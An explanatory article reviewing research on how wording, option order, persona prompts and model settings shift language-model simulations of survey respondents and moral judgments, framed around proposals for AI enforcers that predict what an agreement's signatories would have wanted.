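# How framing and prompts change AI simulations of what people would have wanted

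## What it means to ask a model what someone would have wanted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions in another person's place. A user describes the person, adds a question, and reads the model's output as a forecast of what that person would say. Market researchers and political scientists use these forecasts to test questionnaires and estimate opinion. Others have tried or proposed them for contract disputes, constitutional questions and patients who cannot speak. The forecasts change with the phrasing of the question, the order of the options and the description of the person, even when the meaning of the question stays the same.

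For a market researcher, such a shift means a less accurate survey. The consequences would be much more serious under a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human.) They suggest that groups with rival values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. Agreements between rivals often fail because whichever side later grows stronger can break them. An enforcer that neither side controls would prevent this. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the idea to treaties between countries, provided both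 can verify that all military and police AI on either side follows the treaty.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such arrangements are feasible, for millions of years if need be, and only briefly discuss how likely they are. They recognize that situations will arise that the makers of a long-lasting agreement never considered, and that written records preserve too little to settle them. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, for example, but nobody can work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing far more information. An AI system could talk through a wide range of edge cases with the founders while they are alive, and later use "a huge amount of stored data" about them to predict what they would have thought. MacAskill compares a related step, reloading the original AI to check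 its successors, to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly what the US Constitution means.

The signatories are the people or groups who made the agreement, the enforcer is the AI system that interprets and applies it, and the record is the stored material about the signatories. The enforcer has to use the record to make a counterfactual judgment about what a person would have said or chosen on a question that nobody put to them.

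In *AGI and Lock-in*, when a new situation comes up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and brief it on the facts. Since the verdict might depend on the briefing, the essay suggests briefing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the result.

### Why fixed definitions wear out

An 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua shows the difficulty with a simpler plan, which is to define every term at the start and hold the enforcer to the definitions. The treaty drew part of their border along the bank of the San Juan River. Nicaragua got the river, and Costa Rica got a perpetual right to sail on it "for the purposes of commerce". About 150 years later, the two countries were in court over several issues, including whether that right covered boats carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, and that only the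 old meaning was true to the drafters' intent.

The judges disagreed in the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). The court presumed that the parties to the treaty had meant the meaning of "commerce" to change over time, because the word is generic and the treaty has no end date. Commerce therefore includes carrying passengers, including tourists, if they pay more than a token fare. Villagers on the Costa Rican bank use the river to reach schools and doctors, which is not commerce on any reading the court accepted. The court still held that the parties could not have intended to deprive the villagers of that use, and it inferred a right for them from the treaty as a whole.

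In both steps the judges presumed an intention, without quoting any negotiator on tourists or trips to school. They did not rule that old words always take new meanings, and in other cases the same court has kept the original sense, for instance of the word "dispute" in a treaty of 1836. Freezing a definition therefore still requires a counterfactual judgment about whether the signatories would have wanted it frozen.

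### How a model simulates a person

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which started this kind of simulation, illustrates this with two openings. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is the more likely of the two. In a simulation, the opening is a description of a person, and changing the description changes which answers are likely.

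That description is the persona prompt. Argyle and colleagues took real participants' answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each set into a short first-person text with details such as race, party, age and church attendance. The text ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker voted for, for the model to complete. Newer prompts are more explicit. The prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is simulating a survey respondent in a given country and year, lists the person's answers to several other questions, and asks for the most likely answer with a sentence or two of explanation.

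The researcher then has to read the model's answer, and *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways to do this. With access to the model's internal probabilities, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same option, so that "donald" and "Tru" both count towards Donald Trump. Without that access, the researcher can ask the model to choose one option or to write out a percentage for each. When the model chooses, the software usually draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

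The last step is aggregation over many simulated people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gives the case of Moldova: take real Moldovan survey respondents, turn each into a persona, and average the resulting probabilities. For N personas π₁ to π_N, the predicted share of people giving answer r to question q is

P(r | q) = (1/N) · Σₙ p(r | q, πₙ)

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also tries the alternative, which is to have each persona pick one option and then count the picks. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a hundred personas each give "yes" a 60% probability. Averaging gives 60% "yes", but counting gives 100% if every persona picks its more probable answer.

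The method did well early on at simulating groups. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave an average probability of a Trump vote in 2016 of 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the survey's respondents. Argyle and colleagues added that this does not mean the model can simulate a specific individual.

Sampling a model repeatedly also gives less varied answers than a true random draw would. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 20 survey questions under five personas each, repeating every persona–question pair 50 times. In 57% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. When asked to state the whole population's distribution in a single response, it came much closer to the real survey. The distance fell from 0.46 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. They link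 the repeated answers to the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A simulated signatory who gives the same answer every time is therefore poor evidence that the real one was sure.

An enforcer could run the same steps by writing the persona prompt from the record and asking the model about the new situation. Someone has to choose the model, settings, persona prompt, wording and order. One complete set of these choices is a configuration.

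### The kinds of framing

Framing is any choice in how a question is put that leaves the question itself unchanged, and framing sensitivity is how far the answer moves when only the framing does. The main kinds are these:

- Wording: models judge fewer divisions of a resource to be fair when the question uses the word "fair" in place of "acceptable", according to *Fair Like Us?* (2026).
- Option order: Ahnert and colleagues list the same answers once in the original order and once reversed.
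- Persona cues: *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) has one set of prompts with no persona and another that asks for the answer of an average adult American in a given year.
- Context: the people dividing the resource in *Fair Like Us?* are pirates in one version and siblings or refugees in others.
- Answer format: the model names a candidate, picks a letter that stands for the candidate, or writes out percentages.

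The hard part of the definition is the requirement that a rewording "leaves the question itself unchanged". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not evidence of failure if the two paraphrases might fairly be read in different ways. In the river treaty, for example, the Spanish phrase "con objetos de comercio" could mean "for the purposes of commerce" or, as Nicaragua argued, "with articles of trade". A tourist boat might be allowed under the first reading but not the second, so a model asked about each would be right to give different answers. In a real dispute, the parties will often disagree about whether a rewording changes the question, and each will have a stake in the answer.

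### Three things a changed answer can mean

Suppose a simulated negotiator from 1858 approves of tourist boats with probability 0.8 under one wording and 0.5 under another. This difference has three possible explanations, which call for different responses.

The change from 0.8 to 0.5 may be random noise, in which case running the same prompt again would also have changed the answer. Noise is easy to detect by repeating the identical configuration, and easy to reduce by averaging the repeats. It also seems to be small. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey. The variation between repeated runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that their profiles leave unexplained. Some of the change might be chance, but with a model like that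 most of it probably has another cause.

The model's answer may also change with the wording because the real person's would. The effect of using "fair" rather than "acceptable" resembles one that experimenters had already found in humans. A faithful simulation of someone who reacts to wording must react to it too. In that case, neither of the model's answers is a mistake, and the signatory may have had no single answer to give.

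The remaining possibility is that the reaction is an artefact of the model, and the person would not have had it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and models respond when the context of a moral dilemma changes. All three kinds of change made people more willing to break a rule, but context that stressed consequences had a weaker effect than the others. Most of the models reacted most strongly to that kind of context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examines consumer choices. A cue to reason about enjoyment made Gemma 27B less sensitive to both price and quality and Qwen 8B more sensitive to both, so the two models cannot both be good stand-ins for the same shopper.

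A simulated person's response to framing often mixes a reaction the real person would share with an artefact of the model. Let m(A) and m(B) be the simulated person's average answers under two framings, and h(A) and h(B) the real person's. The model's framing sensitivity is m(B) − m(A), the person's is h(B) − h(A), and the artefact is the first difference minus the second. If the real negotiator's answer would have dropped by 0.1 and the simulated negotiator's dropped by 0.3, the artefact is a drop of 0.2. A simulation can therefore shift in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that people react slightly to the slant of a news story, while simulated people react several times as much. Separating the shared reaction from the artefact requires human answers under both framings, which don't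 exist for a dead signatory.

### Why the answer usually cannot be checked

Researchers test a simulation by withholding answers they already have and comparing its predictions with them. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's replies to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. Suchecki and Florès compared each simulated respondent with the same person's real answers to 15 attitude questions. Both tests require the person's real answers, but an enforcer turns to prediction when the record has no answer, so the prediction can't be checked this way.

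It could still be tested on questions the signatories did answer, and a good score there would be some evidence, though it is doubtful how much. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that such partial checks cannot guarantee the absence of systematic bias, even under optimistic conditions. One reason for caution is that a model may score well because it memorised the answers from its training data. Ahnert and colleagues added a survey on the German election of 2025 to their tests partly to get around this. Memorisation is harder to avoid with historical questions. A model asked today what the negotiators of 1858 would have thought of tourist boats may reproduce the court's published judgment of 2009.

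Models' success at simulating groups carries over poorly to individuals. In the European data, the two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for a person's profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with that person's actual answer. Part of the gap arises because, as Suchecki and Florès note, a survey answer is one noisy observation of an attitude, and the same person might reply differently next week. But an agreement has few signatories, sometimes only two, so errors about individuals can't cancel out as they could across a large group.

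An enforcer can ask a living signatory what they would have wanted, but the answer is a present opinion, which may not match what the same person would have said on the day of signing. The signatory has lived through the years since the agreement, knows who would gain from each reading, and is responding to one particular phrasing of the question. Once the signatories are dead, the enforcer can't get even a present opinion from them. If two configurations of the simulation then give different answers, nothing in the record can show which is right, and whoever writes the query chooses between them.

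## Simulated survey respondents: wording, order and settings

Surveys are the best place to measure how much the writer of a query can change the answer, because thousands of real people have already answered the same questions. Survey researchers also spent decades studying how wording and order affect humans before anyone tried the same changes on language models. They know, for example, that people who read a list of options tend to choose those near the top, while people who hear the list tend to choose those near the end.

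### Changing one thing at a time

For *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about topics such as trust, religion and democracy. They altered each question in ten ways. Some changes reversed the answer options, dropped "don't know", or added or removed a middle option. Others altered only the question, through typing errors, a few synonyms or a full paraphrase, and one combined a paraphrase with reversed options. Nine models answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

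All nine models chose an option more often when it came last. The effect was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. If an enforcer built on that model had to predict whether a signatory would have permitted or prohibited something, whoever wrote the prompt could often determine the prediction by choosing which of the two words to put second.

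Larger models' answers changed less. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to the altered version as to the original on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5%. Some of that gap is probably noise. Rupprecht and colleagues counted a question as fully robust only if the two distributions matched exactly, and the small models' answers varied more even when the prompt stayed the same, so their distributions would rarely match anyway.

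Paraphrasing the whole question changed most models' answers more than swapping in five synonyms did. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together changed answers the most in eight of the nine models. Most models also answered less consistently on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one.

Adding a middle option shifted the larger models' answers towards the centre, as it does with people. On 11-point scales, every model except the smallest chose the midpoint more often than any other answer. A new option changes the question as well as the framing, but a drafter who wants a compromise verdict can still make one more likely by listing it as an option.

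These models answered without a persona prompt, and Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that a persona might make the responses more stable. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) has evidence against this, at least for one small model. Phi-3-mini answered as members of various demographic groups, and the researchers reversed the answer scale at random in half of the runs. In every group, the average answer moved towards whichever options came later, by about a fifth of the scale's length.

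Newer models seem to have much less trouble with option order, although the evidence comes from models answering as themselves, not as simulated respondents. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, 12 of which reversed the options. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was the exception. Order shifted its answers by up to 23 percentage points towards the last option when it had to reply yes or no, and by about 16 points towards the first option when it restated its position in an open format. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some recent models still lean heavily towards "yes" and others towards "no", whatever the content. Switching models may therefore reverse the bias without the user noticing.

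Order is easy to deal with because an answer scale runs in only two directions. A user can try both and average the results, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did. A question, though, can be paraphrased in any number of ways. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) treats equivalent wordings as another source of statistical variance, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

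### Reactions that people do not share

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, checked whether models react to changes of wording in the same way as people. They started from questions in a long-running US opinion panel and built 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. Many of the modifications were ones that earlier experiments had found to move people in a predictable direction:

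| Change to the question | Usual human reaction |
|---|---|
| Ask for agreement with a statement | More people agree |
| Write "forbid" where the original has "not allow" | Answers differ, although the two amount to the same thing |
| Reverse a written list of options | People lean towards whatever is now at the top |
| Add "don't know" to a scale that has a middle option | People without a view spread themselves over both |
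| Remove the middle option | Answers stay near the middle of the scale |

The other modifications were typos and scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. A model that behaved like a human respondent would react to the changes in the table but not to these.

None of the nine models did this consistently, and all of them changed their answers significantly in response to typos. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but it still reacted to typos in three of the five sets of questions. Training a raw model to be a chat assistant by rewarding the answers people rate highly seemed to make models respond less like humans. Chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the raw versions to the changes that sway humans, but more to typos. Where both versions reacted to typos, the effects were on average 68% larger in the chat versions.

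Tjuatja and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the models with known human tendencies without asking people the modified questions. Their study could therefore detect when a model reacted in the wrong direction, but not when its reaction was too large or too small. The models they tested are also several generations old.

Two of their other results are relevant to how an enforcer could test itself. First, how well a model matched human opinions did not predict whether it reacted to wording as humans do. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched US opinion almost equally well but responded very differently to the modified questions. An enforcer might therefore predict the signatories' recorded answers well and still react to a new phrasing in ways that they never would have. Second, people who are sure of their opinion are harder to sway by rewording, but there was no consistent link between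 certainty and steadiness in the models' answers.

The order of questions matters as well as the order of options. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reran an experiment that had asked people about affordable housing at near and far sites, in random order. In four simulated samples, asking about the near site first changed the estimated effect of distance by between 0.10 and 0.37. Among the human participants, the change was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The larger effect looks like an artefact of the models, but the human estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error extends to about 0.24, more than the shifts in two of the models, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between models and people.

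One likely source of such effects is that a model's earlier answers remain in the text it uses to produce the next one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the effect varies with the model, the release, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. If an enforcer interviewed a simulated signatory at length, the verdict on the tenth question could depend on the previous nine. Asking each question in a fresh session would avoid this, though real negotiators also had earlier answers to stay consistent with.

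### Many defensible choices at once

Researchers configure their simulations in very different ways and often don't report the details, according to the review *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026). These choices can have large effects. In *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of a US presidential election, edits that the researchers call trivial moved support for the Democrats from 36.2% to 58.6%.

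Researchers can see the full range of possible results by running every combination of reasonable choices and ordering the results from lowest to highest, which is called a specification curve. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) did this for anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. Its 2,430 configurations produced results ranging from reverse anchoring, through no effect, to an effect stronger than human studies usually find. A researcher could have defended any of these conclusions by choosing which configurations to report.

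*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) applied the same idea to simulated people. Cummins varied the model, its temperature (or, for reasoning models, the reasoning effort), how much demographic detail the prompt contained, and whether the questions came all together, scale by scale or one at a time. He used each of the resulting 252 configurations to simulate the same 85 people, who had filled in two psychological scales. One scale measured how far they believed that people get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

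Cummins scored the simulations on how well they ranked the participants from low scorers to high, and how well they reproduced the overall distribution of scores and the correlation between the two scales.

| Criterion | Benchmark | Result across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Order of participants, belief in a just world | 1 is a perfect match | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Order of participants, gut feelings | 1 is a perfect match | −0.29 to 0.22 |
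| Distance from the real distribution, belief in a just world | 0.05 between random halves of the real sample | 0.19 on average |
| Distance from the real distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 between random halves of the real sample | 0.07 on average |
| Correlation between the scales | 0.26 among the real participants | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The most striking results are in the last row, where people who believe in a just world seem to favour white Americans either much more than other people do or less, depending on the configuration. The configuration closest to the truth used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Because the correlation did not rise or fall steadily with temperature, no simple rule about randomness would have identified the right setting.

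*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that lowering the temperature made predictions of national opinion worse under every prompting method tested. An enforcer who sets the temperature to zero, so that anyone can repeat the query and get the same answer, may therefore get a less accurate answer.

Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Those that were better at ranking people by their belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the scales. How well a configuration matched the distribution of one scale barely predicted how well it matched the distribution of the other. Choosing the most accurate configuration therefore requires deciding which kind of accuracy matters.

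The benchmark came from only 85 people, so Cummins tested how reliable it was. He repeatedly split the real participants into halves and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.26 for a typical simulation, so the simulations were not obviously worse than asking another 40 or so people. But the small sample does not explain why the configurations disagreed with each other, since they all simulated the same participants. Randomness in the model's output does not explain it either, because the configurations with a temperature of zero covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

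The configuration that most often beat the human benchmark included no demographic information and sent the same prompt 85 times. It came close to the right correlation without simulating anyone in particular, so a high score on a summary statistic is weak evidence that a model has captured the people whose answers the statistic summarizes.

### What the range from .23 to .84 means

Cummins then turned to a well-known success, in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict a person's missing survey answer from their other answers. They wanted to know whether the simulated answers were related to each other in the same way as real ones. For each pair of questions, they calculated Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of answers are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). One would expect a high value for party and vote, for instance, and a low one for gender and age. The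 GPT-3 values differed from the human values by only 0.026 on average, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out in that average. Argyle and colleagues called the match "a stunning correspondence".

Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 of the survey's respondents and 66 configurations. Each configuration combined one of four newer models, at a particular setting, with one of three styles of persona prompt (an interview, a short narrative or a list of bullet points) and either all of the available answers or a set that left out most of the political ones. For each configuration, he correlated the simulated values of Cramér's V with the human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated data had the same pattern of strong and weak connections as the real data.

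GPT-3's original answers scored .72. The new configurations ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common, which is about 71% for the best configuration and 5% for the worst. A political scientist using the best configuration could guess which attitudes go together in the United States and mostly be right. Another using the worst would make nearly useless guesses. Both would have used the same survey and general method, and a reviewer would have no obvious objection to either one's choices.

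The .84 needs some caution because it came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, a setting that often produces garbled text. It must also rest on complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 people, since the best score among configurations that reached 100 was .78. The .23 is more reliable because it was still the lowest score among those configurations. Another 13 configurations gave no usable result because the models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. When Cummins dropped those three questions, all 66 configurations gave a result, and the range widened to between .01 and .86.

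GPT-3 also had a lower mean absolute error in its values of Cramér's V (.05) than the best of the 53 usable new configurations (.08). Newer models were not reliably better than older ones in either of Cummins's studies.

One possible remedy is to tune the configuration on questions with known answers and then use it on the rest. Cummins tried this by choosing the best configuration on half of the real participants and testing it on the other half. It worked fairly well with the 500 survey respondents, where the score fell only from .877 to .804. It failed with the 85 participants. The chosen configuration had matched the correlation in the first half almost perfectly, but in the second half it gave −0.02 when the true figure was 0.357. He thinks the difference in sample size is the most likely reason. Success on one task also did not carry over to another. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5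 with full information ranked first in the second study, but only around the 27th percentile at estimating the correlation in the first.

An enforcer would have few signatories to tune on, though perhaps thousands of recorded answers from each. These studies don't show whether many answers per person can make up for having so few people, and Cummins warns against extending his results beyond survey-style prompts built on demographic facts. Simulations of named individuals draw on much longer records and should be tested separately.

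### Which answers stay the same

Some findings hold under almost any reasonable choice. Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, built a grid of 2,592 combinations of model, persona, question framing, tone of the instructions, temperature and number of worked examples. They applied it to six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, and calculated how much of the variation in the answers each choice accounted for.

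On gun control, the framing of the question mattered most, accounting for 16% of the variation, about two and a half times as much as the choice of model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A user therefore can't assume that the factor that matters most on one topic will matter most on the next.

Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in a consistent direction on all three questions, in 95% of cases on two of them and 83% on the third. But on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated parties were 1.71 to 2.17 times as far apart as the real ones. This exaggeration is probably part of the reason the direction was so consistent, because a change of wording has to shift the answers much further to close a gap that is twice its true size.

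Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same exaggeration much more widely. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents to a US survey and an international one. The simulated answers were tied to group membership far more closely than the real ones. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. None predicted individuals better than the strongest of several simple statistical baselines, and on the international survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The greater steadiness that Rupprecht and colleagues found in larger models is therefore not evidence that their answers are more accurate.

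A question seems to be stable when its answer is strongly connected to something in the persona prompt. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models did best on questions about the competence of parties, the performance of the government and trust in institutions, where answers closely follow party loyalty. They got more than 60% of these answers right, and accuracy typically varied by less than 8 points between models. They did worse on questions that call for more personal judgment, such as how the economy is doing. On a question about sovereignty, they were right only 23.3% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a conventional statistical model trained on survey data.

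It also matters which part of the prompt changes. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* lists 14 versions of the instruction that tells a model how to play its part. One version says to prefer moderate answers when in doubt, another to be decisive and avoid the middle, and a third to respond from the heart. The choice had only a modest effect on how well the models, some of them from 2026, predicted average opinion in ten countries. This is good evidence that some rewording is harmless. But the test measured average error over many questions. An enforcer has to rule on one question at a time, and two instructions with the same average error can produce different answers to that question.

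The same researchers found that the description of the person mattered more. They had a language model turn survey answers into short sentences about each respondent. Some sentences included a hedge against reading too much into the answer, so that a person who opposes homosexuality, for instance, would not automatically be treated as conservative on everything else. Predictions were significantly worse without the hedges. Two different sets of hedged instructions did about equally well, so the exact words mattered less than whether the description guarded against stereotyping.

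If simulated signatories to an agreement between rivals behave like simulated voters, they will disagree more sharply than the real ones would have, each taking the position expected of their side. An enforcer that reworded its query a hundred times might find the same disagreement every time and conclude that it was genuine, even though a real negotiator may have been ready to concede the point.

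## Simulated reactions to news stories and reworded dilemmas

Framing affects real people's answers, so a good simulation should react to the same things and by about as much. Researchers can test this by showing different versions of a text to different groups of people, measuring how much the groups' answers differ, and then repeating the experiment with a model.

### A senator's argument

Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, asked 3,318 US adults whether federal spending should rise or fall in five areas: terrorism, crime, health care, economic stimulus and aid to the poor. About a quarter of them, the control group, only answered the questions. The rest also read short arguments about terrorism, crime, health care and stimulus, attributed to an unnamed senator. In the terrorism argument, the senator recalled the September 11 attacks and called for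 more searches of suspicious people boarding planes and trains.

The arguments were meant to sound familiar, so that they would mostly change how much weight people gave to what they already knew. One common model treats an attitude as a weighted sum, A = Σ cᵢwᵢ, where each cᵢ is a consideration for or against something and wᵢ is its weight. For example, someone judging a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally might count free speech in its favour and the risk of disorder against it. In this model, framing changes the weights, while persuasion changes the considerations themselves.

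The effects were small. The terrorism argument raised support for anti-terrorism spending by 3.99 points on a 100-point scale and barely changed the other answers. Researchers compare effects across questions by dividing them by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the control group's answers are spread. The standard deviation for anti-terrorism spending was 24 points, so the effect was about 0.16 standard deviations.

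*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* repeated the experiment with language models, describing the senator's arguments as news-style frames. The researchers simulated 400 respondents for each of the four arguments, using persona prompts that gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the human comparison data, an argument moved answers on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the average was 0.64. The difference of 0.54 standard deviations is an artefact by the earlier definition. On a seven-option question with a spread of 24 points, these averages would move people's answers by about a seventh of a step and the simulated respondents' answers by almost a whole step.

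Qwen was much better at predicting which answers would move. Four arguments and five questions give 20 effects, and Qwen's 20 correlated with the human ones at 0.85. But correlation ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if every simulated effect were exactly six times too large. The 0.85 also rests on few clear human effects, since only four of the 20 were statistically significant in the original experiment, one of them barely. Much of the correlation may just reflect that an argument about terrorism mostly affects answers about terrorism. Google's Gemma-4-26B overreacted less than Qwen, at 0.45, but its effects correlated less well with the human ones, at 0.59.

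The researchers then tried richer personas. They gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and, on some topics, views more liberal or conservative than is usual in that person's party. They drew these traits at random rather than from real people's answers. The average effect fell from 0.64 to 0.39 on Qwen and from 0.45 to 0.31 on Gemma. This removed a little under half of the excess but left the effects more than three times too large.

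It is not clear why the extra traits helped. In the weighted-sum model, a person described by six demographic facts has few considerations, so a new argument can easily outweigh them. More traits would add considerations to weigh against the argument. But the researchers did not run the framing test with equally long personas full of irrelevant detail, so they cannot rule out that the longer prompt simply diluted the argument.

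Correcting the simulation against real survey results did not help. The researchers adjusted the simulated control group's answers to match the real distribution of opinion, then applied the same adjustment to the groups that had read an argument. With Qwen, the average effect rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.69. Tjuatja and colleagues' comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5 also showed that a model can match people's opinions without matching their reactions.

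In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Across three models, the realism of the simulated answers was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted an intervention's effect. Choosing models and prompts for realism could even make these predictions less accurate. Two more experiments, with 20,785 participants, showed the same pattern.

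Other simulations often exaggerate effects too. Cummins describes work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 experimental effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85 but tended to be too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, though the effects were often larger than in people. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, so a simulated person may react to a framing that real people ignore.

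### Small rewordings that change the meaning

Models can also react too little. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of these scenarios, changing few words but altering the meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

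| Original | Reworded | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | …to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator before an elderly neighbor gets in | …an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | …rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
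| Setting traps to kill stray cats | …to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points. It moved GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, did hardly better, at 1.25. All four models had matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.97, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

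Schröder and colleagues attribute this to training on text, which should make a model respond to a new text much as it does to similar strings of words, even when the meaning is different. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. Llama's and Centaur's new ratings did not follow their old ones significantly more closely than people's did, although a separate statistical test still found that both models reacted differently from people.

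The reworded scenarios are also odd, and people disagreed about them more, so an average near zero doesn't always mean that people were indifferent. All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. A current model may well recognize that a barber isn't humiliating anyone, but it could still miss a subtler difference between a new case and one in the record. For example, if the signatories approved of inspections with a week's notice and the enforcer has to rule on inspections with an hour's notice, a simulation based on similar wording would predict that the signatories would approve of those too.

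Over-reaction to framing and under-reaction to meaning need different tests. GPT-4o-mini's ratings before and after the rewording correlated at 0.99, and it condemned the barber because it barely responded to the change in meaning. An enforcer that checked its simulation only with paraphrases might miss this problem and conclude that the model was reliably consistent.

A tendency to answer "no" can cause both failures. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models on realistic moral dilemmas, including some from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They asked about both doing something and not doing it. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no", while the gap for four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models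 tended to answer "no" under either wording. A model that answers "no" both times ignores the reversal in meaning, and it endorses acting under one wording and not acting under the other.

A model may react by about the right amount on average but in the wrong cases. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added context shifted people's judgments by 8 to 12 percentage points and models' mostly by 5 to 15, but often on different dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts correlated with people's at 0.40 when the context stressed consequences, 0.20 when it stressed suffering, and 0.09 when it made the person affected a relative or friend. These figures are rough because the human survey had only 132 participants and 20 dilemmas.

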